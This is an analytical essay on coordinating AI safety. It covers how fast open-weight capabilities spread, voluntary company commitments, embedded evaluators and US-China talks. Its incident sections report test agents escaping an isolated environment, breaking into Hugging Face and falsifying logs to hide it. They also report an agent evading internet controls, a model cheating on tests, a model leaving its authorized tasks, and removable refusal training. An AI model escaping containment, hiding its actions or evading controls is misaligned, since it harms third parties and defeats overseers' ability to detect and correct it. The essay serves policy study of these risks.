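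Getting developers to use a safety method may not be easier than getting them to pay for one, because with a weakest-link good, each developer needs to be confident about all the others. Suppose a safety measure costs each developer 3 and gives each of them 10, but only if every developer adopts it. Nobody can free ride, because a developer that drops out loses the 10 as well. Adopting the measure is worthwhile only if the chance that all the others will adopt it is above 30 per cent. With three developers deciding independently, each has to think that each of the others is at least 55 per cent likely to adopt it. With ten developers the figure is 87 per cent, and with 300 it is 99.6 per cent.

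Hirshleifer's result also assumes that everyone wants the wall to hold. Someone who plans to use AI for an attack has no reason to adopt the safety measure, even if they are confident that everyone else will.

### A calculation with 300 actors

Invented numbers can show how the number of actors affects the choice between restraint and research. Suppose each actor with access to a dangerous AI capability has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, independently of the others. With *n* actors, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a year is 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

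| | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Three actors | 0.3% |
| 300 actors | 25.9% |
| 300 actors, but the three leaders eliminate their own risk | 25.7% |
| 300 actors, all using a shared method that halves their risk | 13.9% |

Here, pooling research does far more good than perfect restraint by the leaders. It does as much good as that restraint once just six of the 300 adopt the shared method.

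The comparison may understate the value of restraint, because it assumes that the other 297 actors get the capability whatever the leaders do. If most of them would get it by copying a model that a leader published, restraint by the leaders could keep the number of actors close to three and the risk close to 0.3 per cent.

Small independent risks add up in nearly the same way as pollution. If 300 actors each pose a 0.1 per cent risk, the combined risk is 25.9 per cent, close to the 30 per cent given by simple addition. Each actor that eliminates its risk therefore helps by about the same small amount, like a country that cuts its emissions. Having many actors doesn't by itself make AI risk different from carbon dioxide emissions.

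The comparison with pollution changes when some actors are much more reckless than others. Suppose 299 of the actors become ten times more careful, each with a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent, but the last one has a yearly risk of 20 per cent.

| | Chance of catastrophe in a year |
|---|---|
| Nobody changes | 22.4% |
| The 299 careful actors halve their risk | 21.2% |
| The 299 careful actors eliminate their risk | 20.0% |
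| The reckless actor becomes as careful as the rest | 3.0% |

Shared research and restraint achieve little unless they reach the most reckless actor. Carbon emissions also come mostly from a few countries, but those are large economies that are easy to identify. The most reckless user of an AI model could be a small, unknown group.

Growth in the number of actors can also cancel progress on safety. If a shared method halves each actor's risk while the number of actors doubles from 300 to 600, the total risk stays at 25.9 per cent. Similarly, more driving can cancel the reduction in pollution from more efficient cars.

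The danger from a published model also lasts after developers stop publishing, because people keep the copies they have already downloaded. By contrast, warming roughly stops once net carbon dioxide emissions reach zero, although the gas stays in the air for centuries. If the chance of a catastrophe is 25.9 per cent a year, the chance of at least one over ten years is 95 per cent, even if no new actor gains access.

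Real risks would be harder to count than this, and they would not be fully independent. If hundreds of actors ran copies of one model, every copy would have the same flaws, and a hidden fault in a popular safety method could affect everyone who relied on it. Defences may also improve, making an old model less dangerous over time.

### How fast capabilities spread

Nobody knows how many actors could cause a catastrophe with AI, but researchers can measure how quickly a new capability becomes available to anyone who wants it. They usually calculate how long open-weight models take to match the scores of closed models, which people can use only through a service the developer controls.

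Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index. In May 2026 it reported that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January. Its estimate the previous October was about three months (Epoch AI, *Open-weight models*). Raschka (2026) used a different index in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* and found that on 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, while the leading American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

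Hacking ability matters more for catastrophic risk than a general score does. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it with 70 short tasks and with simulated attacks on whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks as closed models released four months earlier, but it was nearly seven months behind on the simulated attacks. The gap between open-weight and closed models had been six to ten months for most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability matched that of a closed model from February 2026.

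| Source | What it measured | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General ability | Average, early 2026 | 4 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 months |
| Raschka | General ability | Amazon Ergo | 6 months |
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

The last row comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, which uses Epoch AI's hacking index. GLM-5.3 replaced GLM-5.2 in August, but the two organizations used different tests, so the longer lag doesn't mean open models fell further behind.

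The true lag may be longer than most of these figures. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. One possible reason is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Even if the lag is twice as long as the table shows, it is about a year at most, and governments have rarely negotiated a treaty that quickly.

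Capabilities also spread as they become cheaper. AISI compared pairs of models on the cost of tasks that both could solve every time. A task that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, cost $0.28 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open model released five months later. The gap was smaller between Claude Opus 4.6, at $15.17 a task, and GLM-5.2, at $6.12. These figures use advertised prices, so the actual cost of running the open models may differ. In 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year.

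### Training a model and running a copy

Far fewer people can train a leading model than can use a copy of one. Epoch AI estimates that the American company xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, but labels this estimate speculative. Only a few companies can afford that much computing power.

Matching a leading model takes much less computation than training the leader did. About six months after Grok 4's release, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that scored about the same on Epoch AI's index. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, little more than a hundredth of the number used for Grok 4. That is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations for models that pose a systemic risk, so a model can match a recent leader without triggering a limit based on training compute.

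Running a finished model is cheaper still. One attempt at AISI's simulated attack on a company network cost about $46 with GLM-5.2. AISI also warns that users who have a model's weights can often easily undo the training that makes it refuse harmful requests, and the developer can't monitor them or cut off their access.

Governments can inspect the few companies that train the most capable models, but they could not inspect everyone who has a copy. Publishing a model's weights, or failing to prevent their theft, spreads its capabilities from those companies to a much larger group. Limiting publication would probably slow this spread more than limiting use, although other developers could still catch up with their own models.

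### Using the delay to prepare

Some researchers think trying to stop this spread is the wrong goal. Helen Toner, who studies AI policy, argued in 2025 that societies should use the time before a dangerous capability becomes common to strengthen their defences. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in 2023 that more efficient training lets more actors reach a given level of capability, but that the developers that spend the most usually reach it first, so they can discover new dangers and warn others.

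Anthropic tried something like this in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. It gave access only to selected organizations that defend important software. They used the model to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026).

Four months later, Z.ai published GLM-5.3. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reported that in tests, the model exploited flaws in part of the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. But Irregular, a company that tests AI models, also found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model at hacking that it had assessed, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight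 AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated attacks.

Anthropic's restraint gave defenders a useful head start, but one company's restraint could not stop others from gaining the capability. The head start also depended on a voluntary decision. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, attackers would have had it at the same time as defenders.

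Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face, a company that hosts many of them, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can then stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, a critic, Papadatos, replies that attackers adapt faster. A gang that extorts money from hospitals can change its methods in a week, but a hospital can't rebuild its defences that quickly.

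Publishing a defence sometimes helps attackers before it protects users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested GLM-5.3, an AI model, on security fixes that Mozilla had published for its Firefox browser but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out what each fix was for and produced working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. Mozilla could reduce this danger by delivering fixes sooner after it publishes them, but many organizations would still take time to install them.

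Whether a delay is long enough depends on how long society needs to prepare. If hospitals take nine months to secure their systems and open models catch up in four, the hospitals are exposed for five months. Faster preparation by hospitals or government action to slow the spread could shorten that period. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports an estimate that Chinese models, many of them open-weight, could fall nine months behind. It attributes this to the United States making it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips abroad, and to American developers making it harder to train rival models on their models' outputs. The estimate is a forecast, and Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag of 93 days is much shorter. But if it proves right, enforceable limits on chips will have given defenders more time.

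Adaptation can replace a limit only where a good defence exists. Programmers can repair software within days of learning about a flaw. Vaccines against a new disease take months to develop and longer to distribute, so a lag of four months would protect people much less from an engineered pandemic than from a software flaw. Nobody has shown that a society could defend itself against a highly capable AI system that had escaped human control.

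### Which climate lessons apply to AI

For loss of control, the most useful climate lesson is that an agreement can start with a small group. The danger probably comes mainly from the few companies that train the most capable models, much as a few companies made most CFCs. A limit on those companies could remove most of the risk for a while, but it would have to cover their closest followers within months, because a follower with the same capability could cause the same disaster. A late or partial agreement may also be much worse than a prompt and complete one. Delaying a carbon dioxide agreement by a year adds a predictable amount of warming, whereas a year's delay in controlling advanced AI might do no harm or might include a failure that people can't reverse.

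AI misuse resembles carbon leakage under the Kyoto Protocol, but is worse. In carbon leakage, a factory that moves to a country without emissions limits brings only its own emissions. If a developer publishes a model in a country without limits on AI, people everywhere can copy it at almost no cost. A limit on publication therefore needs to cover nearly every developer that can make such a model, and take effect before anyone releases one. Sharing safety methods is a poor substitute, because an attacker can remove the safeguards from a copied model. Once a model is public, governments have to rely on defences and on catching people who misuse it.

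Among AI risks, ordinary accidents are the most like pollution. An AI agent might delete a company's records or shut down a service by mistake, and the total harm is roughly the sum of many such events. Each developer that adopts a better method prevents some of them, even if its competitors do nothing. Developers also have a reason to adopt it, because their own customers suffer when the agent fails. Pooling research could work well here even without enforceable limits, as sharing advice on explosions seems to have done in the chemical industry. A failure that spread through many power grids or banks at once would be different, because the companies that caused it would bear only a small part of the harm.

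## What voluntary cooperation on AI has achieved

AI companies and governments have voluntarily shared safety research, made promises about how they will behave, and let outsiders check some of their work. A company can do any one of these without the others, though news reports often treat them as one. For example, a company could make a strict promise that outsiders can't check.

### Shared research

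Ten governments launched a network of public AI institutes, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, in San Francisco in November 2024. The founders were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. China was not among them. In December 2025 the members renamed the network the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

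The institutes have tested models together. In the first exercise, American, British and Singaporean staff tried out their methods on Meta's Llama 3.1. In the second, the institutes gave two public models harmful requests in ten languages, including Cantonese and Telugu, and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. A third exercise in 2025 covered AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending emails or running code. The institutes ran these exercises to improve their testing methods, and the models in the first two were already public, so no release depended on the results.

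Individual institutes have had more effect on products. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI wrote that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with another technique could take over the session about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The British institute, AISI, sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of ways around its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of these reports led to changes.

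These findings made products safer, but there seems to be no public case in which an institute's results stopped a release. The repairs were cheap and customers would have wanted them anyway, so developers have good reason to accept such help. It is less clear how they would respond to a problem they could fix only by giving up months of sales.

Companies share research with each other through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined the next year. The founders and charitable donors put more than $10 million into a fund for outside safety research. In March 2025 the members agreed to tell each other about weaknesses, threats and worrying capabilities in their models. They don't publish what they exchange, so outsiders can't tell how often a warning from one company has changed what another did.

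In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models and published the results. Anthropic found that two of OpenAI's models were too willing to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions in a test of factual accuracy. Each company learned something it might have missed, and readers could compare the two accounts. But neither company had promised to change anything as a result.

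### The Seoul promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to each publish a policy on severe risks. Four more joined later. Each company was supposed to state what level of risk it would consider intolerable and how it would stay below that level. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not stay below that level. As written, this is a demanding limit, but each company chose its own threshold and judged whether it had crossed it.

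By late 2025, twelve of the companies had published a policy. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded these policies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. Most companies had not said which capabilities would make them pause development, and the promise not to develop a model means little unless they do.

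Those scores measure what companies wrote, and it is harder to find out what they did. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for public evidence that 16 companies had kept earlier promises, made to the Biden White House in 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was only 17 per cent. Some companies may have had good security that they didn't describe, since describing it could help a thief, so a low score doesn't prove that a company broke its promise.

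### Anthropic withdraws a promise

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause. Under its policy from 2023, it would stop training more capable models if its safeguards were not ready for them. In February 2026 it rewrote the policy without that commitment. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

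Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that it would help nobody if the company stopped while its competitors carried on. The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Anthropic faces the same free-rider problem as the states in the ten-state example.

Critics accepted some of this but worried about what would replace the old rule. Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, told the magazine that without a clear trigger, danger could rise gradually and never set off an alarm. Under the new policy, Anthropic relies more on published risk reports, in which it assesses the danger but which don't oblige it to stop.

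The reversal is good evidence that promises may not survive competition. Anthropic was probably the frontier developer most committed to pausing, and it dropped the commitment as its models came closer to the point where it might apply. It did so openly, which is better than ignoring the old policy, but it needed nobody's consent and faced no penalty. A pause that applied to all the leading developers would have answered Kaplan's objection, but Anthropic had no power to create one.

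### The breaches of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. Its agents got out and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to the complaint described in IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). VOA reported that the agents also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

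The attack ran from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't find until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its technical report on the incident. OpenAI could not have kept a promise to stop when its agents escaped, because it didn't know for a week that they had escaped.

Anthropic then searched its own records and disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three real organizations during badly configured tests, some of them in April. Nobody had forced Anthropic to publish this, and the victims might otherwise never have learned who was responsible.

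OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company paused part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training for several weeks. On 20 September an OpenAI agent evaded controls on its internet access and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run, then announced a wider pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorized tasks in internal tests,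 as Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

These decisions are the best evidence so far for voluntary restraint in AI. No law or treaty required them, and they came during an expensive race. Anthropic paused some training only six months after dropping its promise to do so, which suggests that a company may hold back when it sees a specific danger even if it refuses to commit to it in advance. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is especially encouraging because its developer acted on its own tests, before the public had the model.

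A less generous reading is that the companies stopped only after their agents had broken into other people's systems, and that they chose which work to stop and for how long. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident in its new safeguards, and no outsider had to agree. A two-week pause is also much shorter than the year-long delay for every lab in Gan's model. It gave engineers time to repair a testing environment, but little time to learn how to control a new generation of models.

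Both readings fit the facts, though the companies' cooperation may have been less voluntary than the word suggests, because they knew that governments could punish them under ordinary law. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects American consumers, opened an investigation into several leading developers. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Without a similar company that had nothing to fear from regulators or customers, nobody can say how much of the restraint came from conscience and how much from legal caution. No frontier developer worked under a strict enforceable limit in the same months either, so nobody can tell from the record whether a limit would have prevented the breaches.

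Most of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the companies. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 known incidents. That number came from OpenAI, which told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK points out that these are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. A company that looks harder for such incidents will report more of them and appear more dangerous than one that doesn't look.

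OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found. No court has ruled on the claims. The state wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each proven violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, each defendant would owe $200,000, a trivial amount for OpenAI. A court could count many more violations, though, and the state is also asking for orders to change OpenAI's conduct and for the return of any profits from it, which would matter far more.

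### The proposal to pace development

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. It proposed that companies let independent evaluators work inside them, that the industry coordinate how fast it develops AI, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators whatever its rivals did. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that developers needed to set a pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators.

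Amodei's essay and Anthropic's new policy are both based on the idea that a company can let evaluators in on its own without giving up much, but would fall behind if it slowed down alone. Since September, the industry has made some progress on letting evaluators in. It has announced no common pace of development, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta has implied that an industry-wide slowdown isn't necessary. Gan finds that adding more labs makes each one race harder, so an agreement on pace may become more valuable as the number of developers grows, but it will probably also become harder to reach.

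### Evaluators inside the companies

Before these pledges, evaluators mostly worked from what a company chose to send them. For example, when METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 report on the risks of automating the company's own research, it saw five passages cut from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The review was serious, but METR could ask only about things it knew to ask about.

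Anthropic announced on 15 October that METR staff had begun to receive employee-like access. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all the evidence about its models because some of it would help malicious actors or reveal commercial secrets. Outsiders can instead examine the evidence and publish their conclusions.

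OpenAI followed on 16 November, the day California sued it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts. The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks to examine whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and similar behaviour, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Apollo Research will investigate whether models try to undermine the safeguards meant to control them. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the terms.

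The two largest teams have quite different conditions:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, data and records for four agreed topics |
| Talking to employees | Employees can share almost everything | Approved employees, with OpenAI involved before substantive talks with others |
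| Publishing | No prior approval, but Anthropic can remove limited kinds of information | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

Apollo Research also can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, so readers will at least know that something is missing.

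Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, thinks this falls well short of Altman's promise. Von Arx told NPR that none of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal messages and only two seem to be allowed to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Employees can point to problems that an outsider would never think to look for. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI fired, had been its technical contact for two outside investigations of the Hugging Face attack. Korbak called Altman's phrase "employee-like access" an overpromise that OpenAI now wants to walk back quietly.

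OpenAI says that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) is pleased that OpenAI voluntarily let credible assessors in, but argues that it has not kept Altman's pledge. He also notes a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion. His judgment of the arrangement seems fair. By late November Anthropic had started to do what it promised, at least for METR, and OpenAI had begun a narrower pilot.

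Even Anthropic's version leaves some important choices to the company. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no shares in it and should not depend on it financially, but it still selects them. According to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*, it has sorted them into three levels, and not all can publish without its permission. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has some reason to soften its criticism. The obvious fix is for a regulator or an industry fund to choose the evaluators.

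Evaluators can reveal a breach, but someone still has to act on their findings. The scenario behind Gan's model includes a system in which outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. The scenario's forecasters judged that this system would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 per cent. That estimate assumes both assessors and a cap, but Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted only the assessors.

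### The White House accord

The one-page accord that six companies signed on 29 September commits them to controls that monitor models during training and use, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and a board committee to review the audits and make sure the company fixes any problems. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) contrasts it with President Trump's June order, also voluntary, for the government to examine advanced models before release.

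The signatories were still settling dates for most of this when they met officials on 3 December. They agreed to form the internal team by the end of the month and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA. OpenAI says that its embedded assessments support its commitments under the accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets this as a sign that political pressure forced OpenAI to act. If so, the accord has already had some effect without a penalty. It may also have given OpenAI a promise that is easier to keep than Altman's, since an outside auditor doesn't need an employee's access.

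The government could still strengthen the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. A federal task force is studying how existing liability law applies to AI companies and should report by about the start of February 2027. However, Andrew Ferguson, the FTC chair and a vice chair of the task force, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out competitors.

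### The United States and China

In September, the American and Chinese governments agreed to a dialogue that includes a channel for urgent messages about dangerous incidents. Experts who spoke to VOA expected little more than a first exchange of views in November. Before he left for China, Bessent said the talks would also try to prevent misunderstandings and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

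Trump and Xi Jinping met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The main result on AI was the unwritten understanding that humans should take part in military decisions, which Bessent described as a major achievement of the trip. That could matter a great deal if both armed forces follow it. But neither can inspect the other's command systems, and an officer who approves every recommendation a machine makes is technically taking part in the decision. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported on the day of the meeting that the details of the incident channel were still to be settled. The two governments do not seem to have announced any exchange of testing methods.

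In public, the leaders sounded further apart than their officials. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow rules to stifle it. He has also made clear he doesn't want to share the American lead with China.

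Xi's position sounds more cooperative, but China would give up less because, as the country that is behind, it would lose little from a joint slowdown and gain a lot from shared technology. Xi also named no limit that Chinese developers would accept. Trump's refusal is what simple race models predict for a country that thinks it can stay ahead. Neither statement is much evidence of what either government would do if offered a limit it could verify.

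Three days before the leaders met, the United States tightened an enforceable limit that applies only to China. The Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to keep their lead. But chip controls also give China a reason to suspect that the United States talks about safety in order to stay ahead.

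The incident channel is the most practical part of the dialogue, because a false alarm about a cyberattack could hurt both countries. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, Beijing might assume that the US government had ordered it, and a quick message could prevent retaliation. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need to require their own companies to report serious incidents and then agree on which ones to pass on. The White House accord contains no such requirement. In July, OpenAI did not work out that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face until a week after the attack ended, so Washington would have had nothing to tell Beijing during that week.
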